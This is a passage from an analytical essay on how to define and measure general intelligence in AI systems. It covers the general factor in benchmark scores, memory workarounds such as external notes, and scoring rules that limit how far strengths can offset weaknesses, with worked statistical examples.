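Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialisation makes better use of limited resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at them. They cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers concentrated on that problem. The arithmetic is correct if each task needs its own share, but a child who learns to read can use the same skill in history, chemistry and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks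 can help when the tasks have a common structure, and that it can hurt when they compete for a model's capacity. How much a system loses by being broad therefore depends on how its abilities are related, which can't be determined from a theorem about all possible problems.

### Breadth in what a system can learn

Most people would say that a newborn baby will become generally intelligent, but fewer would say that it already is, which complicates its use as an example. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can do a job on Monday also needs to know its present abilities, however it got them. Learning ability is the better guide to what a system will be able to do later, particularly in unforeseen situations.

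Learning ability is still not an alternative to breadth, because a system can learn quickly in one area and slowly in another. The three ARC tests all use coloured grids and are all meant to measure how well a system copes with novelty, yet ARC Prize lists models with similar scores on two of them and very different scores on the third.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
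| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored about the same on the still puzzles, but in the games one scored 28 times as high as the other. Testing them only on the puzzles would have suggested that they were about equally good at learning something new. The list doesn't give the harness used for each score, so some of the difference may come from the harnesses. Some may also come from training on puzzles of the older kind. Both explanations are further reasons not to judge a system's learning ability from one type of task.

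All the definitions in this section include a range of tasks for this reason. Legg and Hutter add up rewards over a set of environments, and Chollet averages over a scope of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues reject generality as a goal, but their description of adaptability includes both the time a system takes to learn and "the range of tasks capable of being learned". Their ideal system would need to be able to surpass people at any human task, a requirement at least as broad as the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues.

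An examiner could use those ten domains to choose what to teach. For history, the examiner could give a system the history of an invented country and see how much it has to read before it can explain that country's civil war, instead of checking how much history it already knows. For hearing, the examiner could teach it an unfamiliar rhythm and count the repetitions it needs before it can keep time.

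## Do different abilities rise and fall together?

If one underlying factor drives every mental ability, an examiner can measure it with a few good tests and infer how the mind would do on others, which makes the long lists of domains unnecessary. But if abilities vary independently, a high score in mathematics doesn't predict memory or planning, so the examiner has to test each ability separately.

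The research group Epoch AI has partly taken the first approach. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for "general capability", on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low even if it is very good in its own field, so the index is a good summary only of models whose abilities mostly rise and fall together.

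### A century of human test scores

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and others have found the same pattern ever since. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two tests at 0.45 to 0.50 and report that the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer, puts the general factor's share at 40 to 60 per cent.

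The pattern holds across different sets of tests. When different researchers build separate test batteries, the general factors they extract correlate with each other at more than 0.95. The factor also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. Researchers have found something similar in mice, dogs and orangutans.

The general factor still leaves about half of the variation in test scores unexplained. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and the scores on both follow a bell curve, about one in six people in the top tenth on the first test will score below average on the second. A single measure is useful for comparing large groups, but it is a poor substitute for testing a particular ability in one person.

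### Why human abilities correlate

The oldest explanation is that different abilities share a common cause. Spearman imagined a supply of mental energy that every task draws on. Later psychologists proposed the speed or efficiency of neurons, or a network linking the frontal and parietal regions of the brain. Krakauer calls this kind of cause "psychological g" and distinguishes it from "psychometric g", which is just the statistical pattern.

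Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern needn't have a single cause. He thought of the mind as a large collection of small elements, with each test drawing on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 elements that vary independently from person to person, and each test adds up a random 50. Two tests will share about 25 elements, so their correlation will be about 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5, as in real human data. Yet twelve such tests would probably have no element common to all of them. Dhar and colleagues made the same point about AI, arguing that overlapping tasks could explain why scores correlate.

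A third explanation is that abilities help each other to grow. A child who knows more words can follow more complicated arguments, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. Han van der Maas and colleagues turned this idea, called mutualism, into a mathematical model in 2006, using equations that ecologists had developed for species that benefit one another. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes how growth in each ability is partly independent and partly due to the others. For two abilities, x₁ and x₂, the equation for the first is

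dx₁/dt = a₁x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁m x₁x₂/K₁.

Here a₁ is the ability's own rate of growth, K₁ is the level it would reach by itself, and m is the strength of the help it gets from the other ability. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + m x₂, and the same holds for x₂ with the subscripts swapped. If a child's separate limits are 10 for vocabulary and 4 for reasoning, and m is 0.25, the child ends up with about 11.7 and 6.9. If these limits are unrelated across a population and vary equally, the final abilities will still correlate at 2m/(1 + m²), or about 0.47.

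There is some direct evidence for this. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Rogier Kievit and colleagues studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism fitted the results better than either a general factor or investment theory, on which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge but that knowledge does little to improve their reasoning.

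Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same thing in 227 children aged 6 to 8. They also used simulations to check that such data would have favoured a rival theory if it had been true. Neither study was an experiment, so something else, such as good teaching, might have contributed to both kinds of improvement. The studies also cover only two abilities, and mutual help could strengthen correlations that began for another reason.

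Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a fourth explanation, process overlap theory, in 2016. Like Thomson, they think tests correlate because they use some of the same processes, but in their theory the overlap mostly involves a few processes, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind. Nearly every difficult test requires these, so a person who is weak in them will do worse on many different tests. The theory treats these processes as separate and doesn't identify any of them as general intelligence.

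All four explanations can produce a correlation of about 0.5, so we can't choose between them from correlations alone. They differ about what would happen if an ability changed. Mutualism predicts that if a teacher improves a child's vocabulary, the child's reasoning will later benefit. On Thomson's account, practice helps only with tests that use the elements it has strengthened. Someone could improve every ability by changing one thing only if the abilities had a common cause.

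### The general factor in AI models

Researchers can study AI in the same way by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. The final version of Ilić and Gignac's study, published in 2024, used results for 3,862 language models on the Hugging Face website. Many were slight variations on each other, so Ilić and Gignac kept only 591 that were reasonably distinct. They chose twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

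Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation. Both numbers are higher than usual for people. Ilić and Gignac had expected a narrower factor for each of the four kinds of test, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, which no person could answer without getting tired, so the scores contained little random error. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities. Nine of the twelve came from a single exam, MMLU, and none measured vision, short-term memory or speed.

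Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they were unsure whether it was intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skills the models had picked up in training. They left the question open, although Krakauer reports that they decided on achievement. Their correlations could not settle it, because a model that has learned more about everything will do better on every test, regardless of how well it can learn something new.

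Other researchers have since found a strong general factor using different models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten popular benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used 19 short tasks from one collection, including puzzles about dates, sarcasm and shuffled objects. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used leaderboard results from July 2026 and counted each reasoning-effort setting of a model as a separate model.

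| Study | Systems | Tests | Size of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variation |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% of all variation |

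The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the methods differ and Kearns leaves out variation specific to each test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component captures less of the variation, about half. Its benchmarks were more diverse and included tests of understanding videos, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from those of similar models.

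The studies disagree about how many further factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) in 29 models. According to Zhu, another team found eight in 60 models. The *ADELE technical blog* cites such conflicts as a reason to test a much wider range of abilities before drawing conclusions about structure. The number of factors also depends on the statistical rule for deciding when to stop counting.

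A factor too small to pass such a rule may still be useful. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on each of four benchmarks designed to resemble paid work, using their scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. This small improvement disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. A single number is mostly enough for someone who only wants to rank ordinary language models.

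### Size, date and money

AI models differ from people in ways that could easily produce a general factor. Some models are thousands of times larger than others, and newer models usually have better training methods and more data. If a sample includes both GPT-2 from 2019 and a model from 2025, the newer one will do better at almost everything. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models, but it warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures.

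To remove this effect, Krakauer predicted each score from a model's release date and then correlated what was left over, using 19 models' scores on five tests: MMLU, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and doctoral-level science. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. All ten correlations remained positive, from 0.47 to 0.90, so a model that was unusually good for its date on one test tended to be unusually good on the others.

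In Zhu's larger sample, adjusting for date reduced the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This fall is uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a drop of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

Kearns instead adjusted for size, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is mostly a proxy for size, and that it disappears in a better statistical model. In his preferred statistical model, two large factors account for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variation, and a third accounts for 14 per cent.

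Kearns's results support the first conclusion better than the second. Size explains 47 per cent of the differences in his dominant factor, so it clearly matters. But he also ran a version that left out size and differed from the standard method only in how it rescaled the scores. It produced almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. So the rescaling, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

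A general factor would still be real if size explained it. If making a model larger improves its history, arithmetic and reading together, size is the kind of common cause Spearman was looking for, and engineers can measure it directly. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such an effect in the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. The general factor rose reliably with size. Once they had accounted for that factor, size made little further difference to most of the benchmarks, with the exception of one that tests knowledge.

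Hardy and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions did much better on the part of an instruction-following test that the general factor didn't explain. These models seemed to do worse on the corresponding part of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, but this effect varied a lot with the choice of questions, so it may not be real. If it is, developers who improve one ability can damage another, which a single score would hide.

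Even a strong general factor that remains after every adjustment might reflect what companies choose to pay for. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do at apparently unrelated tasks, and improving it improves all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

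Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in its second component. Models that score highly on this component are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and that focus evidently did not make the models exceptional at mathematics as well. But the component was only borderline significant, and the analysis includes no models from after 2025. Epoch AI thinks the large sums developers spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though such training could also improve a wide range of abilities.

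The question matters for breadth because a model whose skills were each trained separately could have gaps wherever developers didn't train one. If the skills instead come from a shared underlying ability, a model that was good at everything tested would probably be good at many untested things too. The most direct test would be to give models an unfamiliar kind of task and see whether the usual ranking holds. Epoch AI points out that this is hard because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

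### Is there specialisation beneath the general factor?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024 as companies began to build different kinds of models. He divided models by release date and calculated the first component's share in each period, using four tests:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
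| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

There are too few models to establish a decline. With four models there can be at most three components, so the largest must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. Krakauer accepts that the result for the last period is only descriptive, but he treats the earlier decline as real. The average correlation fell from 0.90 with eight models to 0.73 with seven. For a single pair of tests, a difference that large in such small samples could easily be due to chance.

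The tests were also becoming too easy. When every new model gets nearly full marks, the remaining differences come mostly from careless errors and badly written questions, and scores stop correlating even if the models are no more specialised than before. Zhu's component of 79 per cent comes from models available in July 2026, long after the supposed decline. It covers a different and more difficult set of tests, so it can't show that nothing changed, but the general factor certainly still exists.

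Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialisation. He removed the first component from the scores of his 19 models and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He infers that, apart from their general ability, models get better at some things at the expense of others.

The method would produce almost exactly this average even without any specialisation. All five tests contribute nearly equally to the component, with weights between 0.44 and 0.46, so removing the component is almost the same as putting the tests on a common scale and subtracting each model's average from its five scores. If a model's scores are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2, its average is 2 and the remainders are 1, 0, 0, −1 and 0, which add up to zero, as they must for every model.

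Since the sum of the remainders is always zero, its variance is zero too. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. Let v be the variance of the remainders on each test, assumed to be equal, and let c be the average covariance between two tests. With five tests there are ten pairs, so

5v + 20c = 0, and c/v = −5/20 = −0.25.

For k tests, the average correlation between the remainders is −1/(k − 1). With five tests, it would be −0.25 even if each score were just general ability plus independent random error. Krakauer's −0.24 is therefore no evidence of specialisation. Neither is his finding that four negative correlations persisted between two periods in the four-test version, because the average there is forced to be about −0.33.

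The differences between pairs are more informative. If −0.25 were the true value for every pair, correlations in a sample of 19 models would mostly fall between about −0.63 and +0.23. Four of Krakauer's are outside that range:

- competition mathematics and doctoral-level science, +0.59
- school mathematics and programming, +0.53
- programming and doctoral-level science, −0.68
- school mathematics and doctoral-level science, −0.80

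So the general factor probably has some structure beneath it, with the two mathematics tests in different groups. Krakauer interprets the groups as reasoning and the execution of familiar procedures. They could equally be hard tests and easy ones. As models improve, they make rapid progress on easy tests first and on hard tests later, when they have little left to gain on the easy ones. That would separate the tests into two groups even if they all measured the same ability.

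In an appendix, Krakauer uses a standard test to check whether the second component is larger than random numbers would produce, and finds that it isn't. This is weak evidence against specialisation, because the first component is so large that the second could not have passed. The sizes of the five components add up to about 5 on his scale, and the first accounts for 4.5. That leaves about 0.5 for the other four combined, but the second alone needed to exceed 1.48. A test like this could therefore miss a small group of related abilities.

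None of this shows an ordinary trade-off, where improving one ability makes another worse. Suppose a model scores 50 in both programming and science, and its successor scores 70 in programming and 90 in science. The successor is better at both, but after subtracting each model's average score, programming appears to have fallen from 0 to −10. Krakauer's date-adjusted correlations are all positive, which fits uneven progress better than gains in one area with losses in another.

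### A strong general factor in three narrow models

A general factor can be strong even when everybody shares a gap in ability, as when all five people in the earlier example lost three points for memory. The gap can be almost total, as it is for these three invented models, which took four tests, each scored out of 100.

| | Writing | Mathematics | Coding | Learning from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
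| Model A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 2 |
| Model C | 80 | 70 | 60 | 3 |

Every pair of tests has a correlation of exactly 1, because the scores on each test rise in equal steps from Model A to Model C. A single general factor accounts for all the variation, which is a stronger result than anyone has found in people or in real AI models. Yet none of the three models can learn from experience to any useful extent.

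Studies of how abilities correlate are most likely to leave out the abilities that every model lacks. If all three models had scored zero for learning from experience, their scores would not vary, and a researcher would have to drop the test because it could not be correlated with anything. The same would have happened with long-term memory storage on the hundred-point scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

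This is a serious problem for one proposed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Ilić and Gignac, Gignac and Eva Szodorai suggested that AGI should refer to the pattern of positive correlations rather than a level of ability, since psychologists find general intelligence in people at all levels. On that definition, the three invented models would provide perfect evidence of AGI, and so would three models with a tenth of their scores. If someone deleted models A and B, the evidence would vanish, although model C could still do everything it did before. The definition may be useful for describing a population, but not for deciding whether a particular machine is generally intelligent.

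A strong factor still makes a single measure useful. Anyone who knew the pattern in the table could work out a similar model's other scores from its mathematics score alone, and would correctly infer that it was almost unable to learn from experience. But somebody would first have had to test that ability. The inference would also fail for a model built differently, such as AlphaGo, which none of these studies would include because it can't take the tests.

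A gap like the invented one has appeared in practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, there was little evidence that they learned from one game to the next. A model could rank first in the world on a general index despite this weakness if its competitors shared it. To detect the weakness, an examiner has to compare the model with a standard outside the group, such as how much a person improves after several games.

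## Can strength in one ability make up for weakness in another?

A model that learns nothing from one board game to the next could still keep notes. With good enough notes, it might play its tenth game as well as a person who remembers the first nine. People disagree about whether the notes would remove the weakness or only hide it.

The same disagreement arises when someone adds scores for different abilities into a total. On the hundred-point scale, GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, and a simple total lets the first score offset the second. Compensability is the degree to which a scoring rule lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another.

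### Three places to keep a memory

Suppose a customer tells a company's AI assistant on Monday that she is allergic to nuts, and on Friday she asks it for a recipe. The assistant could still have the information in any of three places:

- The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. If Monday's conversation is still there, the model can read it again, but this stops working when the session ends or the window fills up.
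- An external store is a collection of notes outside the model. On Monday the harness saves "allergic to nuts", and on Friday it searches for notes relevant to recipes and adds what it finds to the prompt.
- The weights are the model's parameters, which training adjusts. After further training on Monday's conversation, the model could avoid nuts without reading anything about them.

*A Definition of AGI* calls workarounds that use a strength to cover a weakness "capability contortions". For example, programmers give a model an entire codebase to read because it can't remember the code from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. They say search tools likewise hide the model's lack of memory for its own experiences, and that anyone who mistakes these workarounds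 for breadth will misjudge how close AGI is.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) compares an external store to a diary. A lesson in a diary helps only if its owner thinks to look it up, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson always has it. If the customer asks for "something to take on a picnic", a search for picnics may not find the note about nuts.

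The opposing view is that a substitute counts as an ability if it works. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system can keep learning without continuously changing its weights, by improving its notes and how it manages them. DeepMind's taxonomy also defines memory by what a system can keep track of, without specifying how. The opposing view is right in principle, because if the assistant never suggests nuts, the customer has no reason to care where it recorded her allergy. The complaints about cost, attention and scale concern how well the workarounds perform, so better workarounds would answer them.

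Xu and colleagues have a further argument, that notes are an inefficient way to learn how things combine. Take a hospital with its own rules for combining 100 drugs, which make 4,950 pairs. Suppose a model with fixed weights gives the right advice on 60 per cent of the pairs that are not in its notes. If its notes cover n pairs, its accuracy over all of them is at most

n/4,950 + (1 − n/4,950) × 0.6.

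To reach 90 per cent, the model needs notes on at least 3,713 pairs. A model that learned the hospital's underlying rule through training might need far fewer examples. But the figure of 3,713 assumes that the model gets only 60 per cent of new pairs right. A model that can work out the rule by reading its notes will do well on new pairs, and Xu and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't apply once a model reaches 90 per cent that way. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games and used them to plan, so the best models can at least sometimes do this.

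### How well notes work in 2026

*Cortex* (2026) describes a simple way to find out whether notes could help a model. Researchers test the model with the relevant information in its prompt and again without it. If the model does well only with the information, it has a memory failure, which a note can fix. If it does badly both times, it may be unable to use the information at all, and notes won't help.

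Notes sometimes make up for memory failures better than retraining does. In a preregistered test reported in *Externalise the Memory* (2026), an agent succeeded about 49 per cent of the time when it could look up its past experience, and about 26 per cent when it had been trained on that experience instead. The two versions also differed in their other training, but in an exploratory comparison with identical weights, adding the lookup raised the success rate by 34 percentage points.

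Notes are also better for exact recall. Three of the ten points for memory storage are for reproducing things like an address or a grocery list. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) points out that a store can return the original text, which is hard to reproduce word for word from a model's weights. LoRA is a way to adjust those weights with little compute, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it as a possible basis for long-term memory. Writing a fact into the weights also doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching small models twenty facts in sequence. The models answered new questions about a fact better after training on varied statements of it than after seeing one statement repeatedly.

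*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports results that favour changing a model's weights. In its experiments, a small model, Qwen3-8B, was taught to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. One method changed only the model's instructions. It raised performance in finance by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. The only method that left all three scores at or above their starting levels changed the weights, using the previous version of the model as a teacher.

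These findings are compatible. The method that forgot finance kept rewriting a single set of instructions, so advice about biology could displace advice about finance. A store that keeps every note avoids this, but it grows, and harnesses often summarise old material to save space. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), Zahn and Chana found that this summarising lost 60 per cent of the facts in a model's context and silently dropped some of the rules the model was supposed to follow.

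*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much systems gain from experience by running each one with and without its memory. In one test, a model answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so remembering what the columns mean should help. Halfway through, the tables change and some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

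The measure is the improvement due to memory as a share of the largest improvement possible. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. The best average across six domains was 25.4 per cent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. With the same simple approach, GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 per cent. One purpose-built memory system matched that, and two others gained less than half as much. Models often repeated early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong.

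Asawa and colleagues tested models released between December 2025 and April 2026, and none of their systems updated its weights. On this evidence, notes can substitute for lasting memory, but only weakly. Retraining is not yet clearly better, so notes can be criticized for how they perform but not simply for being notes.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a harder exam released in October, consists of 120 sequences of five work assignments that build on one another. In one sequence, the system lists the bug fixes that affect an old chip design, and later has to adapt the fixes, test them and write up the remaining faults for customers. Systems can keep notes, but their weights stay fixed. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished 23.3 per cent of the sequences, even with one chance to revise each failed assignment.

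This could be due to strict marking as much as poor learning. An assignment has about 27 criteria on average, the system has to meet every one, and failing an assignment ends the sequence. A system that never forgot anything and had a 99 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would have about a 76 per cent chance of passing an assignment (0.99²⁷). It would clear about 48 per cent of all the assignments and finish 26 per cent of the sequences, which is close to the real result. Only a comparison of results with and without notes could show how much of the failure came from memory.

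### From the average to the weakest score

The exam's marking has no compensability, since excellent work on 26 criteria can't make up for failing the 27th. The hundred-point scale is at the other extreme, because a point gained anywhere offsets a point lost anywhere else. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, describes a range of rules in between. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

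M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p).

The exponent p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. A system that scores 90 and 10 in two domains has an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30, a harmonic mean of 18 and a minimum of 10. A system that scores 50 in both domains gets 50 on all four measures.

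On the 2025 exam, GPT-5 scored 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 out of 100 in the ten domains. The zero is for memory storage. The table shows what would happen if only that score changed.

| Rule | Storage at 0 | Storage at 10 | Storage at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 48.5 | 52.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 37.0 | 45.4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 | 20 |

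Raising the storage score from 0 to 10 adds 1 point to the arithmetic mean and 48.5 to the geometric mean. Raising it from 10 to 20 adds another 1 to the arithmetic mean but only 3.5 to the geometric mean. It is hard to believe that remembering a little overnight could take a mind from no generality to nearly halfway to full generality, and that remembering twice as much would then hardly matter.

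Fourati nevertheless gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. This is because he replaces every zero with a small positive number, one millionth, so that a single zero doesn't wipe out the whole score. With the scores written as fractions of 1, the calculation is

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.153.

That is 15 per cent. Fourati used a version of the profile with a total of 58, which has 0.5 for working memory and gives 15.7, or 16 after rounding. The millionth determines the answer. A floor a thousand times smaller would halve the score to about 8 per cent, and one a thousand times larger would double it to about 31. (Fourati's main formula uses scores out of 100. Applying the same floor to those would give about 10.)

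To avoid choosing one exponent, he prefers to plot M(p) for every p from −1 to 1 and take the average height of the curve, which he calls the area under the curve. GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24. These figures depend much less on the floor, and GPT-5 would still score about 22 per cent with a true zero in its place. Fourati argues that 24 is more realistic than 58, noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. But this is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit.

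The measure also depends heavily on which abilities it includes. Fourati applied it to 17 ordinary benchmarks, including tests of science, coding and chart reading, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 per cent. None of them tested whether a model could remember something from an earlier session. He accepts that such a score describes only the abilities tested.

A strict rule for combining scores depends more than a lenient one on having the right list of abilities. Suppose a system has full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90, its geometric mean without the floor is 0, and its area under the curve with the floor is about 38 per cent. These results are the same whether the missing ability is memory storage or hearing. Fourati wants competence in all "essential" faculties, but his formula does not identify which ones are essential.

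The score also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. GPT-5's 60 for hearing is a weighted average that includes three zeros. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within domains, hearing falls almost to zero and reasoning falls from 70 to 19, or to 5 if every part of reasoning counts equally. The overall score of 24 per cent therefore lets strengths offset weaknesses within a domain but restricts this between domains. Fourati treats it as an upper bound for this reason, but a lower figure would depend just as much on where someone drew the boundaries.

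Fourati justifies being strict by arguing that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest limits the rest. *A Definition of AGI* likewise compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, even though the paper's total score is a simple sum. The positive correlations between human abilities, which Fourati cites, don't show that a weak ability limits the others. Thomson's theory, for example, explains these correlations without any ability limiting another.

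Whether a weakness matters depends on how a task uses the abilities. If an assistant must understand a spoken request and then reason about it, and succeeds at these steps 50 and 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task 45 per cent of the time. Perfect reasoning would raise this only to 50 per cent. But if it can answer a question either from memory or by looking it up, with independent success rates of 10 and 90 per cent, it succeeds 91 per cent of the time, and its poor memory hardly matters. A formula that combines ability scores using one fixed exponent therefore can't suit both tasks.

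### How hard the tasks are, and how even the success is

Averages also ignore difficulty. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues argue that any agent with limited resources must fail somewhere, so they call an agent general if it succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty. They measure that level separately from how evenly the agent succeeds below it.

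If ψ(h) is an agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, its capability is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

Its spread is

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²),

and its generality is 1/S. The formula resembles the one in Dhar and colleagues, which gave a lower generality score to a model for solving harder tasks, but it doesn't have that fault. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 both have zero spread, so they are equally general and differ only in capability.

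Two agents can also have the same capability and very different generality. Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 10. Agent A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while Agent B solves half the tasks at every level.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, Ψ | 5 | 5 |
| ∫ h ψ(h) dh | 12.5 | 25 |
| Spread, S | √(25 − 25) = 0 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality, 1/S | infinite | 0.2 |

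Agent B solves some very hard tasks but fails half of the easiest ones. Someone who knows how hard a task is can predict whether Agent A will succeed, but can only guess whether Agent B will.

An uneven profile of task scores can be misleading about how general an agent is. In an example from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, two agents have the same average score on six tasks. The first looks more general because it gets a reasonable score on all six, while the second fails two completely. But the second agent's failures are on hard questions, and it does consistently well on easy ones. The first agent gets every question in one subject wrong, including the easy ones. The task scores don't show this because each task mixes several subjects.

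Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes of varying difficulty and found almost no correlation between capability and generality (0.03). On puzzles that involve finding a missing letter in a series, two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people tested. The programs could solve some difficult series that followed such progressions, but not easy ones with a different pattern.

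For memory, the result depends on how examiners measure difficulty. Remembering a friend's name overnight is easy for most people, so on a human scale of difficulty, a model that can't do it fails an easy task and loses generality. But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also allow examiners to estimate difficulty from how many agents fail. If the agents are all language models without lasting memory, the same task counts as one of the hardest, and failing it barely lowers a model's generality.

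### Which tasks should count?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that no rule can avoid choices like this. In his view, calling a system "general" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, the probability of each, a measure of success, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. Even the geometric mean weights every domain equally and only adds a penalty for unevenness.

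He also proves that, for a finite set of tasks, the lowest average that any choice of weights can produce equals the lowest single score, which is the score the strictest rule uses. An examiner who could choose any weights could put all the weight on memory storage and give GPT-5 zero, or put it all on mathematics and give it 100. A cautious examiner who had no idea which tasks would come up would therefore use the minimum.

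Majumdar overstates his result when he says that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being general, as long as there is some task it fails. His proof requires a change big enough to push the system past its permitted failure rate. If a system may fail 5 per cent of tasks and currently fails 1 per cent, an examiner would have to replace just over 4 per cent of the mix with tasks it fails. That is a small change, but a system with fewer failures or a higher limit could still count as general after a larger one.

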